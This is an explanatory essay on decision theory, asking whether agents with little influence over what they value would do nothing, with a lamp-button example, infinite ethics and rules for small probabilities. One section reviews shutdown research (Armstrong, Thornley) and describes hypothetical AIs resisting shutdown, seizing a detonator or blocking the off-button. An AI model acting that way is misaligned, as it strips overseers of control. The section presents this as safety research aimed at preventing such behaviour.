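# Would an agent that can hardly affect what it values do nothing, and do policies made for improbable worlds do harm in the others?

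## What does it mean for an agent's values to be hard to influence?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it can't be sure what its acts will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine. It needs acts to choose between, beliefs about what is likely, and preferences about how things turn out. In most textbook problems it also has a fair amount of control over the things it values, as when a gambler who wants money can place a bet. But an agent can also value something it can hardly affect, such as the result of a distant war or the average happiness of every creature that has ever lived.

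Two claims about agents of this sort sound plausible:

- **Inactivity.** An agent whose values are hard to influence would take no action in pursuit of them, whatever the opportunity (it would be "catatonic", so to speak).
- **Harm across worlds.** Such an agent would act for the sake of the few improbable situations in which it can make a difference, and the policy it adopts for those situations would do harm in all the others.

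The two claims can't both be true of the same agent, since an agent that never acts on its values can't do harm by pursuing them, but both could be false. Finding out whether either is true requires a few terms from decision theory and a more careful account of "hard to influence".

### Worlds, utilities and influence

A *world* is a complete way things might be, including everything the agent doesn't know. The agent gives each world a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In practice it can lump together worlds that differ only in ways it doesn't care about.

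A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent values, with higher numbers for outcomes it values more. The numbers needn't stand for pleasure, and they needn't be selfish. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over worlds, of each world's probability times the utility the act yields there:

EU(a) = Σ p(w) × U(a, w)

where a is the act, w runs over the worlds, p(w) is the probability of a world and U(a, w) is the utility of doing a in it.

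Suppose a gardener has fifty seedlings outside on an evening when the chance of frost is 0.2. If she leaves them uncovered, all fifty survive a mild night and none survive a frost. If she covers them, the cloth crushes five and the other forty-five survive either way. Her utility is the number of seedlings alive in the morning, so covering them has an expected utility of 45 and leaving them uncovered has 0.8 × 50 = 40.

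The standard advice is to pick an act if no other act has higher expected utility, so she should cover them. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) gives the ethical version, in which a person ought to do one of the acts "for which the expected value of the world is maximal". He calls this a selection rule and distinguishes it from the rules that determine which things have value and how their values add up. The distinction is useful because a utility function doesn't pick an act without a selection rule, and two agents with identical values and beliefs can behave quite differently if they choose by different rules.

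*Influence* is the difference in utility, within one world, between the agent's best and worst available acts:

I(w) = max U(a, w) − min U(a, w)

where the maximum and the minimum run over the acts open to the agent. The gardener's influence is 45 in the frosty world (forty-five survivors against none) and 5 in the mild one (fifty against forty-five).

Influence measures how much the choice matters in a given world, but not which choice is better. Covering the seedlings is better if the frost comes and worse if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, covering gains 0.2 × 45 = 9 seedlings in the frosty world and loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 in the mild one, which gives the same advantage of 5 as comparing expected utilities. Covering is therefore the sensible choice, even though four times out of five it crushes five seedlings with no benefit. If covering had been better in both worlds, with the same amounts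 of influence, its advantage would have been 9 + 4 = 13. In general, the gap in expected utility between two acts is at most the sum of each world's probability times the influence there, and it is smaller than that sum whenever different worlds favour different acts.

An agent can have influence without knowing how to use it. Someone with one try at a four-digit padlock has plenty of influence over whether it opens, because whichever of the 10,000 combinations is correct, she could dial it. But she doesn't know which one to dial, and all of them are equally unlikely to work. She lacks information, which is different from having values that are hard to influence.

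Utilities have no natural unit. If the gardener counted pairs of seedlings instead of single ones, every figure above would halve, but the comparisons between her acts would stay the same. So an influence of 0.000001 is small only relative to something else, such as the influence the same agent has in another world or the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes it can imagine.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An example is "Cover the seedlings if the thermometer reads below four degrees at dusk, and otherwise leave them." An agent that follows a policy can act differently in two worlds only if it observes something different in them. If a reading of three degrees sometimes comes before a frost and sometimes before a mild night, the gardener will cover her seedlings in both cases. The worry about harm across worlds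 depends on this limit, because an agent that could always tell which world it was in could do what was best there.

### Four ways to have little influence

"Hard to influence" runs together situations that have rather different structures.

Suppose a resident takes shorter showers because she wants her city's reservoir to be full. Each shower saves thirty litres out of ten billion, in wet years and dry years, whether or not her neighbours join in. Her influence is small in every world. How much that should bother her depends partly on whether she looks at litres or percentages. Bostrom argues that for anyone who values a total in a finite universe, only the absolute difference counts. He imagines that civilisations on a hundred thousand other planets each had a holocaust of their own. The human one would then be a minute share of all suffering, but it would have destroyed just as many lives.

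A voter who cares only about who wins a mayoral election can almost never affect what she values. In nearly all the worlds she considers possible, the margin is hundreds or thousands of ballots, so her vote doesn't change the winner. In a few improbable worlds, the other votes tie exactly and she decides the result. Averaged over all these worlds, her influence might be the same as that of the woman with the short showers, but the voter's is concentrated in the few worlds with a tie.

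If the voter cared about the size of her candidate's majority instead, the same ballot would make a difference of one vote in every world, and she'd be like the resident with the reservoir. So we can't tell from an agent's circumstances alone whether its influence is small, or where it lies. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related conclusion about power. He sets out to formalise the idea that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He finds some truth in it, but also finds that one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. For example, a lighthouse keeper has a great deal of influence if she values the safety of ships off her coast, but almost none if she values the rainfall in Peru.

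Some values combine the reservoir's structure with the ballot's. Average utilitarians hold that the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. According to *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, one extra unit of welfare for one creature raises that average by at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ units on a cautious count of the mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, but by one whole unit if that creature is the only one that exists.

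Influence can also be exactly zero in every world. Suppose a football fan is watching a recording of last night's match and hoping that her team won. Shouting at the screen or wearing her lucky shirt can't change the score. But for her influence to be exactly zero, this has to hold in every world to which she gives any probability at all. If she thinks there is one chance in a billion that the shirt works backwards in time, then there is a world in which she can affect the result, and her situation has the same structure as the voter's, with much longer odds. Whether an agent's influence is exactly zero therefore depends partly on what the agent believes, and an agent that is never entirely certain of anything will seldom meet the condition.

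The remaining possibility is a total so large that no act changes it. A cook puts a ten-kilo sack of flour on a kitchen scale that only reads up to five. If she adds or removes an apple, the needle doesn't move, even though the apple has weight. Unlike the football fan, whose acts change nothing she cares about, the cook changes a part but sees no change in the total.

Adding one to a finite total, however large, makes it bigger by one. For an addition to make no difference, the total must either be at the ceiling of its scale or be infinite. Bostrom points out that an infinite universe with infinitely many happy and unhappy people would contain infinite totals of good and bad. In the usual arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes nothing. If the good and the bad are both infinite and of the same size, the net total is undefined, and so is influence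 when it is defined as a difference between two utilities.

Bostrom calls the resulting problem "infinitarian paralysis". He describes a theory on which all acts are ethically on a par. An agent that follows such a theory is *indifferent*, meaning that it ranks all its available acts equally. This is different from being *inactive*, which means taking no action in pursuit of one's values. An indifferent agent has no reason to prefer action to rest or rest to action, so something besides the ranking has to settle what it does.

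### Moving the thing valued, and altering the valuing

People also speak of values that are "easily changed", and the phrase has two meanings that have little to do with each other.

An agent's values can be hard to influence in two senses. The things it values may be hard to change, or its valuing may be hard to alter by persuasion, manipulation or redesign. Someone who values a tidy desk can get one with ten minutes' work, so their values are easy to influence in the first sense. A teenager's passion for a band may fade over a summer, so it is easy to influence in the second. Difficulty in one sense does not determine difficulty in the other. A woman who has longed for world peace since childhood, and whom nobody will ever talk out of it, has values that are very hard to influence in both senses. Her neighbour may have become interested in distant galaxies through a television programme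 and may lose interest after watching another. His valuing is easy to alter, but he can no more affect the galaxies than a lifelong astronomer could.

Much of the literature on changeable values is about machines that learn what to value as they go along. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that such a machine can't start out as a blank slate, because it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn, and that whatever values it does start with can then influence the ones it ends up with. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* gives a partial definition of a learning process whose outcome depends only on some outside fact that the agent can't control. The term "uninfluenceable" can mislead, because such an agent can't influence how it comes by its values but might still find it easy to get the things it then values.

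From here on, unless stated otherwise, "easy to influence" and "hard to influence" describe the thing the agent values. The agent's utility function stays fixed, and its influence is how much its actions can raise or lower the utility.

### The lamps on the sealed planet

A single invented case will help to keep the arguments comparable. An agent values only the number of lamps lit on a sealed planet. It gives no weight to its own comfort, to the effort it spends, or to anybody else's wishes. In front of it is a button. The agent thinks that one of two worlds is the real one:

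- In the *closed world*, which has a probability of 0.999, the button does nothing.
- In the *open world*, which has a probability of 0.001, pressing the button lights 1,000 lamps.

The lamps stay dark in both worlds unless the agent lights them. The button looks the same in both, and the agent can't tell from what it has observed so far which world it is in.

| | Closed world (0.999) | Open world (0.001) |
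|---|---|---|
| Lamps lit if the agent presses | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lamps lit if it doesn't press | 0 | 0 |
| Influence | 0 | 1,000 |

This has the same structure as the voter's problem, with all the influence in one improbable world. Small changes produce the other structures. If the button lights exactly one lamp in either world, on a planet where billions are already burning, the agent's influence is small but dependable, like that of the woman with the short showers. If the probability of the open world is 0, the agent is as powerless as the football fan. It is also powerless if infinitely many lamps are already burning, because another thousand don't change the total.

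In either world, other people may live near the button and care a good deal about what the agent does with it. Their interests don't appear in the table, because it records only what the agent values.

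## Does having almost no influence give an agent a reason to do nothing?

Common sense supports the claim that an agent with almost no influence would do nothing, since people mostly act in order to change things. A woman may care about a war on another continent and read about it every morning, but if she can't fight in it, pay for it or talk to anyone who runs it, she does nothing about it. The argument is roughly that an agent's reason for an act comes from the difference the act makes to what the agent values. The smaller the difference, the weaker the reason, and an agent whose acts would make no difference has no reason to act and so does nothing.

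The agent with the lamps looks like an even better candidate for doing nothing than the woman. Its button almost certainly has no effect. The woman also has lunch to make, but the agent values only the lamps, so if it doesn't act for them, it has no other reason to act.

*What Would You Do Without Morality?* asks people to imagine that nothing is right or wrong, and whether they would then stay in bed because they had no reason to get up. It then asks what they would do once they got hungry and stumbled into the kitchen. Hunger gives a person a reason to move that has nothing to do with morality, but the lamp agent never gets hungry.

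Still, the argument for inactivity has two gaps. An agent with almost no influence may still have a tiny reason to act, and even an agent with no reason to act doesn't necessarily have a reason to stay inactive.

### Worlds where nothing depends on the choice

For any two acts a and b, the difference in expected utility is

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ p(w) × [U(a, w) − U(b, w)]

If both acts yield the same utility in some world, the bracket for that world is zero, so the world doesn't affect the comparison, however probable it is. For the lamp agent, the closed world contributes 0.999 × (0 − 0) = 0 and the open world contributes 0.001 × (1,000 − 0) = 1. Pressing therefore yields one more lamp than waiting, in expectation.

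The value of the closed world doesn't affect the choice. Suppose five million lamps burn there whatever the agent does. Pressing now then has an expected utility of 4,995,001 and waiting has 4,995,000, so the gap is still one lamp. That is a tiny improvement as a percentage, but the agent gets the 4,995,000 either way.

After the cancellation, we are left with the open world's probability times the difference the act makes there. Multiplying by a positive probability can't change the sign of that difference, so the agent ranks its acts as it would if it were certain of being in the open world. If we cut the probability from 0.001 to 0.000001, pressing is still better, by an expected thousandth of a lamp. Ranking its acts this way doesn't change the agent's beliefs. If someone asked it whether the lamps would light, it would say they almost certainly wouldn't.

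*The despair of normative realism bot* describes a robot that keeps acting even though it thinks its actions probably don't matter. The robot ranks outcomes by whatever is written in an envelope, which it believes is in a platinum chest deep inside Mount Everest. After its mining expeditions find nothing, it comes to think the envelope probably doesn't exist, in which case no act ranks above any other. It still premises "my actions (though not my beliefs) on the envelope's existence", and ends up looking for money to search for chests in curled-up dimensions.

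The essay also allows for a different outcome, in which the robot's reasoning breaks down with a kind of error message. Which of the two happens depends on how the robot scores the worlds without an envelope. If every outcome there gets the same number, the numbers cancel. If the outcomes get no number at all, the sum has a hole in it and there is nothing to subtract. (Infinite totals can cause similar trouble.)

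Cancellation also requires that the choice not change the probabilities of the worlds. Imagine a lever beside the button that raises the probability of the open world from 0.001 to 0.5. If the closed world is dark, the agent should pull the lever and then press the button, for 500 expected lamps instead of one. But suppose five million lamps burn in the closed world and none in the open one. Those lamps don't affect whether the agent should press the button, but pulling the lever would lose about 2.5 million expected lamps to gain 499, so the agent shouldn't pull it.

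### A small number isn't a weak motive

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which option the agent chooses, as with the gardener's pairs of seedlings. If the agent counted its lamps in billions, pressing would have an expected utility of 0.000000001 and waiting would have 0, so it would still press.

An agent that maximises expected utility and values only lamps takes the act that is best for lamps, even if it is better by only 0.000000001 units of utility. It doesn't need a minimum amount of utility to act, because it has no other values that compete with lamps. People do seem to need a stronger motive, since a faint wish often comes to nothing, but a person's wish has to compete with tiredness, habit and many other wishes.

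A designer could build an agent that acts only when the expected gain exceeds some threshold, such as 0.01. This agent would press the button if it counted in lamps and wait if it counted in billions of lamps, which seems silly, since the unit changes neither the lamps nor what the agent can do. The designer could avoid this by setting the threshold at a hundredth of a lamp, but the threshold would then work as a penalty for acting, and the agent would in effect care about something besides lamps. Decision rules that disregard small probabilities are a less arbitrary way to get an agent that waits.

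Rounding could also make a machine miss the difference. Computers commonly store numbers to about sixteen significant digits. With 10¹⁷ lamps already burning in both worlds, a machine that calculated the two totals before comparing them would round away the extra lamp and find a tie. Subtracting world by world before adding up would preserve the difference, so this kind of inactivity would be a fixable arithmetic error.

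An agent that maximises expected utility can still be inactive. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that theorems about consistent preferences don't on their own imply that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense. For instance, an agent that valued only its own stillness would maximise expected utility by never moving, even though it could affect what it values extremely easily.

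### What does make the agent wait

If the lamp agent also values the charge in its battery, pressing can be worse than waiting. Say a press uses up charge that the agent values as much as two lamps, whichever world it is in. Pressing is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent waits.

The closed world no longer cancels out of the comparison, because a press there loses 2 units of value and achieves nothing. It contributes 0.999 × (−2) = −1.998, while the open world contributes 0.001 × (1,000 − 2) = 0.998. The choice now depends on the probability of the open world, which didn't matter when only lamps counted. The agent presses if that probability is above 0.002, waits if it is below, and is indifferent at exactly 0.002.

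Multiplying the values of both the lamps and the charge by a billion doesn't change what the agent chooses. Multiplying only one of them may well do so, because it changes how many lamps the agent would give up for a full battery. So an agent's influence over one thing can be too small to act on only in comparison with its influence over something else it values.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, works through an extreme example. He considers a future AI with two values. One of them, U₁, might be the number of paperclips it makes, and its acts can move this anywhere between 0 and 100. The other, U₂, is the fraction of all Hubble volumes that contain a "cookie". (A Hubble volume is roughly as much of the universe as an observer in one place could see, and a cookie is a small data file that other AIs could build cheaply.) As long as U₁ isn't negative,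 the AI's overall utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂

where γ is a weight, which Bostrom sets at 0.1, and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. He then supposes that intelligent life is so rare that only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence that could build a cookie. U₂ can't rise above 10⁻²⁰⁰, so even with U₁ at 100 the cookies can add only about 10⁻¹⁹⁹ to the total. The paperclips swamp them, and in practice the AI would ignore cookies altogether.

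But Bostrom includes the ε term so that the AI will still pursue cookies if U₁ is zero, and any positive ε is enough for that. So a value that has almost no effect alongside a much stronger one can determine everything the AI does when the stronger one is absent. Even when the stronger value is present, the weaker one could decide between two equally good ways of making paperclips, though exact ties are presumably rare.

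Thinking uses resources too, but an agent can save them by acting without deliberating, rather than by doing nothing. Suppose pressing a button uses no charge and gains one expected lamp, but working out whether to press it uses charge worth 1.5 lamps. An agent that deliberates over each button and then presses it loses half a lamp per button on average. It would do better to ignore all buttons, as most people sensibly do with chain letters. But it would do better still to press every button it comes across, which takes just as little thought and gains the expected lamp each time.

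The claim that such an agent would do nothing is probably plausible mostly because of costs and rival values. People often stop acting on a value because their effort would be better spent elsewhere, and if their influence is small enough, this can be the right decision. But they usually keep acting on their other values, as the woman who can't affect the war does when she gets up to make lunch. Even the lamp agent, when it sits still to save its battery, is looking after something it values and can easily influence.

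### When influence is exactly zero

If the probability of the open world is 0 and the agent values only lamps, pressing and waiting both have an expected utility of exactly 0. The standard advice is to pick an act if no other has higher expected utility. That permits either act, so something else has to break the tie.

An agent that rates pressing a dead button and waiting equally will reliably do nothing only if its tie-breaking rule favours doing nothing. If it flips a coin, it presses half the time. If it faces a hundred dead buttons and picks at random from the hundred presses and the option of waiting, it waits less than one time in a hundred. If it takes whichever of its best options comes first alphabetically, it presses, because "press" comes before "wait".

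In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random, so such an agent would not stay put by default. On other views, an agent that lacks a preference sticks with the status quo. One drawback he sees in those views is that there may be no obvious status quo. For a robot halfway across a room, for example, the status quo could be standing still or walking. If it is walking, sticking with the status quo would mean continuing to walk.

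Any other value, however slight, will also break the tie. A football fan who knows she can't change the score of a recorded match may shout at the screen because she enjoys shouting.

*Unsuccessful agents*, a short note on what counts as an agent, discusses programs that maximise utility in places where they can't get what they value. One has no input or output, but the note still classes it as an agent. It would look completely inert to an observer, but only because it has no means of acting, and it would look the same if it valued something easy to influence. The note also describes an environment that works out what the agent is trying to achieve and does the opposite. An agent that noticed this might have an excellent reason to do nothing, but the reason would be that its actions made things worse, not that they had little effect.

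### Could an agent be sure of having none?

For an exact tie of this kind, the agent has to give a probability of exactly 0 to every world in which it has influence. Thornley argues that competent agents avoid such zeros. An agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way, by conditioning on evidence, follows Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. If P(H) is 0, the answer is 0 for any evidence the agent thought possible. In Thornley's illustration, the agent could hear the booming voice of God announce that the hypothesis is true and it would still give it no chance at all. It might also accept a bet in which it loses the farm if the hypothesis is true and gains nothing if it is false. A lamp agent that was certain its button was dead could watch lamps come on every time it pressed and put the whole thing down to coincidence.

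Thornley makes this argument about how long an agent will keep running, but it carries over easily to influence. Bostrom similarly notes that an AI's motive to stop other AIs from arising in remote parts of the universe could affect its behaviour even if it can't stop them, as long as it gives nonzero credence to the possibility that it can.

Assigning a probability of 0 isn't always a mistake. A dart could land on any of infinitely many exact points, and the usual mathematical treatment gives each one a probability of 0, even though the dart will hit one of them. The argument against zeros is more convincing for a plain hypothesis like "this button works", which the agent could easily come across evidence for.

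A positive probability of influence isn't enough to give an agent a reason to act, either. The football fan may think there is one chance in a billion that wearing her lucky shirt helps her team, and one in a billion that it costs them the same number of goals. The two possibilities cancel, so she again has no reason to prefer wearing it or not, even though she has influence in both worlds. But they cancel only if they balance exactly, so the slightest evidence either way would give her a reason to choose.

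An agent whose utility function gives every outcome the same number also has zero influence, whatever it believes. Such an agent values nothing, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. A more interesting case is an agent that doesn't mind how one matter turns out but cares about others.

### Indifference about one matter

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) starts with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. But an AI with its own motivations has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent about one matter while it otherwise keeps following its own motivations.

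Thornley has a more recent proposal for the same sort of problem, namely how to make sure that artificial agents don't resist when people want to shut them down. He calls a possible life of an agent a *trajectory*, and two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of timesteps in both. He proposes training agents to meet this condition:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories.
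- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

Suppose an agent wants paperclips. It prefers whichever of two ten-step lives has more paperclips, and the same goes for two twenty-step lives. But it has no preference between a ten-step life with five paperclips and a twenty-step life with a million, and adding any number of paperclips to either would not change that.

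Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*. It differs from a tie in utility, which a small improvement to one side would break. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers the mint with chips to the plain mint. No assignment of one number to each flavour can represent all three attitudes.

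Thornley argues that this agent wouldn't resist shutdown, even if agents without a preference choose at random. A competent agent never faces a straight choice between two lengths because, for the reasons given above, any length it gives a positive probability under one act also gets a positive probability under every other. Resisting can only shift probability from some lengths to others, and he thinks competent agents won't give anything up to make such shifts when they have no preference between the results. Similarly, if a wheel is about to pick your free ice cream, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the spin.

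From these premises Thornley proves what he calls *Neutrality*, which is roughly that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. In his main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Life of one step | Life of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
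| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 expected paperclips and resisting yields 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser of expected paperclips resists. The neutral agent compares the two acts separately for each possible length of its life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting whether it lives for one step or two, so it allows shutdown.

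With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger result, on which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. This is meant to show that the agent can be useful. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account now, or $3 one step later if it is still running. If a dollar counts the same whenever it arrives, the agent gives the two possible lengths equal weight and adds up the results. Waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits. Thornley compares such an agent to someone who is sure that nothing they do can change their chances of dying at any given moment. That person might stop worrying about their cholesterol, but they'd still go to work and save for a holiday.

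So an agent can behave as though it had no influence over one matter and still be energetic about everything else. It is unclear whether developers can reliably train capable AI systems to be like this. Thornley and his co-authors report that a training method works well on some simple agents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about more capable ones. The proof also covers only situations in which resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley expects nearly all situations to be like this, because resistance takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

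One of his exceptions is an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts the agent down. People can no longer reach the button, even though the agent would have left it alone if it had been anywhere else.

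## Which decision rules would leave the agent with no reason to act?

Whichever world the lamp agent is in, pressing the button lights at least as many lamps as waiting, and in the open world it lights more. The agent can therefore prefer pressing without calculating expected utilities. It needs only the principle of *dominance*, on which one act is better than another if it does at least as well in every world and better in some world with a positive probability. So an agent that values only lamps has a reason to press unless its decision rule violates dominance or it can't compare the outcomes. Philosophers have described rules of both kinds, sometimes for respectable reasons.

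### When the totals are infinite

Infinitely many burning lamps would leave the agent powerless, and Bostrom argues that merely suspecting something like this is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the lamp agent gives a one-in-a-million chance to a third world, in which infinitely many lamps burn whatever it does. The expected utility of pressing is then

0.000001 × ∞ + (a finite amount) = ∞

and the expected utility of waiting is also ∞. The finite amount is still about one lamp higher if the agent presses, but adding a lamp to infinity makes no difference. So an agent that is nearly certain its planet has finitely many lamps ends up with a tie, even though pressing dominates waiting.

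Bostrom, writing about ethics, calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed amount of value, it contains infinitely many things at least that good and infinitely many at least that bad. He thinks recent cosmology makes it likely that the actual world is like this, though he treats the evidence as tentative. Using averages instead of totals doesn't help, because ten extra units of happiness for one person raise the average by 0.00001 if there are a million people, by 0.00000001 if there are a billion, and not at all if there are infinitely many.

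An agent's own preferences can limit how much it values something, which an ethical theory may not allow. Bostrom points out that a person who won't give up everything for a minute chance of Heaven doesn't want Heaven infinitely much. The lamp agent might likewise care less about each further lamp. But someone who holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts can't make that sum finite by wanting it less. The problem therefore mainly affects agents that add up value without limit, whether from moral conviction or because someone designed them that way.

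Bostrom reviews many repairs, several of which change how value is added up. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, for instance, proposed comparing infinite worlds by their finite parts. If each day of an immortal's life is worth 1 unit, then a life that is the same except that day two is worth 3 is ahead by 2 over any finite set of days that includes day two. By this rule the second life is better, which gives someone a reason to improve the immortal's second day.

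This method ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. An agent that is unsure what its acts will lead to needs that measure to weigh likely small losses against unlikely large gains. Stronger versions of the method, which rank worlds that differ in infinitely many places, have another problem. Suppose two in every three guests are happy in one hotel with infinitely many rooms, and only one in three is happy in another. The stronger versions rank the first hotel higher, but the guests could turn either arrangement into the other by swapping rooms, with nobody any happier than before.

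*Hyperreal numbers* would supply the missing distances, because they include infinite quantities that do grow when one adds to them. If ω is the value of the immortal's plain life, the life with the better second day is worth ω + 2. If one act guarantees ω + 2 and another yields ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise, the second act is worth ω + 3(1 − p), so it is the better choice when p is below 1/3. But some comparisons are arbitrary. An endless life whose days are worth 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on has a running total of 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and so on. Whether this life is better than, worse than or as good as an endless life worth nothing depends on a technical choice that mathematicians make when they set up the numbers, and nothing about the two lives settles which choice is right.

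Another approach is to count only the changes that one's act causes, since these may be finite even if the world is infinite. Bostrom objects that a person would then have to do good even when she is sure it won't raise the total value of the world, which is awkward if she began by thinking that the total was what mattered. He also objects that she can't be certain current physics is right. If she gives any probability to causing changes in infinitely many places, the expected value of her changes may be undefined, which would again leave her with no reason to act.

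Bostrom's *extended decision rule* is the repair most like acting for the few worlds in which one can make a difference. An agent following it first compares its acts by the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad. If several acts tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected value assuming the world is finite. Feeding the starving therefore still beats committing genocide when the world is almost certainly infinite, because it does no worse if the world is infinite and much better if it is finite. The lamp agent presses its button for the same reason.

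Bostrom worries about the strict priority that the rule gives to infinite values. If an act raised the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent, the agent would have to do it even if it were certain to destroy a million human species as a side effect. Far-fetched possibilities, such as a god who would reward an act and another who would punish it, would leave the decision unaffected only if they cancelled perfectly. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if all our hunches and analogies balanced to the last decimal place.

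A better reply is that ordinary decency may also be the best policy for infinite prospects. A decent society is presumably more likely to survive, and perhaps to discover new physics that lets it create infinitely many happy people. Bostrom grants that the rule may not be very radical in practice, but he dislikes the justification: "Could the wrongness of genocide really dangle on such a dainty thread?" This seems like a good objection to a theory of why genocide is wrong, but a much weaker one against an agent that just wants lamps and only has reason to plan for the finite worlds.

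Someone could also leave infinite worlds out of the calculation, but this can distort ordinary decisions. In Bostrom's example, an official has to fund one of two groups of physicists. The group with the slightly stronger application would work on a theory that implies an infinite world, and the other group on a theory that implies a finite one. Funding research does more good if the theory is true. An official who ignores infinite worlds therefore ignores the cases in which funding the stronger application would do more good, and she funds the weaker one.

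### Setting aside what the act can't affect

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more optimistic. They ask whether an infinite universe undermines longtermism, which is roughly the view that what it's best to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Their answer rests on subtracting before adding. Instead of comparing two infinite totals, the agent takes the difference at each *location* (a person, say, or a point in space and time) and adds up the differences. When outcomes are uncertain, it compares acts a and b by the sum

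Σ v × [P(l has value v | a) − P(l has value v | b)]

over every location l and every value v that it might have. If the sum is positive, a is better.

Suppose infinitely many lamps may be burning on the far side of the lamp agent's planet. Each has the same chance of burning whether the agent presses or waits, so its bracket is zero. The 1,000 lamps wired to the button each have a 0.001 chance of burning if the agent presses and no chance if it waits. They contribute 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so pressing is again worth one expected lamp.

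This works only if the agent can match up locations across outcomes, so that it makes sense to ask what happens to the same lamp under each act, and if the sum is the same in whatever order the agent adds the terms. The second condition is guaranteed to hold if the act changes the chances at only finitely many locations.

The agent may still have physical effects on the others. After the universe runs down, random fluctuations might go on producing conscious brains for ever, and even the gravity of a moving hand might affect which ones appear. But Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that we have no evidence that any particular brain is more likely to appear under one act than another, so the brains make no difference when the agent compares its acts.

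Harder cases arise if people might one day create new universes or perform infinitely many computations. An act might, for example, raise the probability of an infinite population from 0.50 to 0.51. If everyone in it would have a good life, the sum is infinitely positive, and the act outweighs any finite consideration. If half the lives would be worth 1 and the other half −1, the agent has to add up infinitely many terms of 0.01 and infinitely many of −0.01, and the result depends on the order in which it adds them. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that some such choices may have no better option. They also think that acts that affect humanity's long-term survival probably shift such probabilities, at least very slightly.

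So their answer doesn't entirely remove the threat of paralysis, but the remaining threat is mostly to agents that might affect infinitely many things. An agent that can hardly affect anything should usually be at less risk.

Few philosophers accept that an infinite world leaves us with nothing worth doing. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite Quentin Smith as an exception, since he argues from roughly these premises to a kind of moral nihilism. Most people treat the same conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong. Even if Smith is right, the result is indifference, which gives no more reason to do nothing than to act.

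### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to make the lamp agent indifferent is to have it ignore improbable worlds. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea to a 1714 letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. If the lamp agent ignores every probability below 0.01, it ignores the open world. Pressing and waiting then both yield no lamps, so they tie.

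The cost becomes obvious when there are more buttons. Suppose the agent has 1,000 of them, each with an independent 0.001 chance of lighting 1,000 lamps. The probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the agent considers each button separately, it ignores them all. It gives up a 63 per cent chance of lighting at least 1,000 lamps, and an expected total of 1,000 lamps, even though pressing the buttons has no downside.

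A defender could say the agent should apply the cut-off to the whole plan of pressing all the buttons. That gives the right answer here, since 0.63 is well above 0.01. But then the answer depends on where a plan begins and ends. If the buttons turn up one at a time over fifty years, the agent has to treat today's press as part of a fifty-year plan, or it will go back to waiting. And if a thousand different agents have one button each, it isn't clear whose plan it is.

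The same difficulty arises for outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If every way counts as a separate outcome, an agent with a probability cut-off ignores all of them and doesn't care whether it gets the ten years, which can't be right.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, called *tail discounting*. The agent sets aside the best and worst extremes of a gamble, up to some small probability at each end, and compares its options by their expected value in the remaining cases. It uses the extremes only to break ties. This avoids the problem with the ten years. It also gives the lamp agent a reason to press, because pressing and waiting tie in the remaining cases and the extremes favor pressing.

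So even a rule designed to play down small probabilities needn't make the agent inactive, though a very small drawback can stop the agent from acting. If a press also used charge worth a millionth of a lamp, pressing would be worse in the normal cases, and the agent would give up one expected lamp to save the charge. An agent that maximised expected utility would keep pressing until a press used charge worth a whole lamp.

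Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* discusses an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Smith for ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a cut-off. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. Given that margin, if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, we may also ignore those whose probability is close enough to zero.

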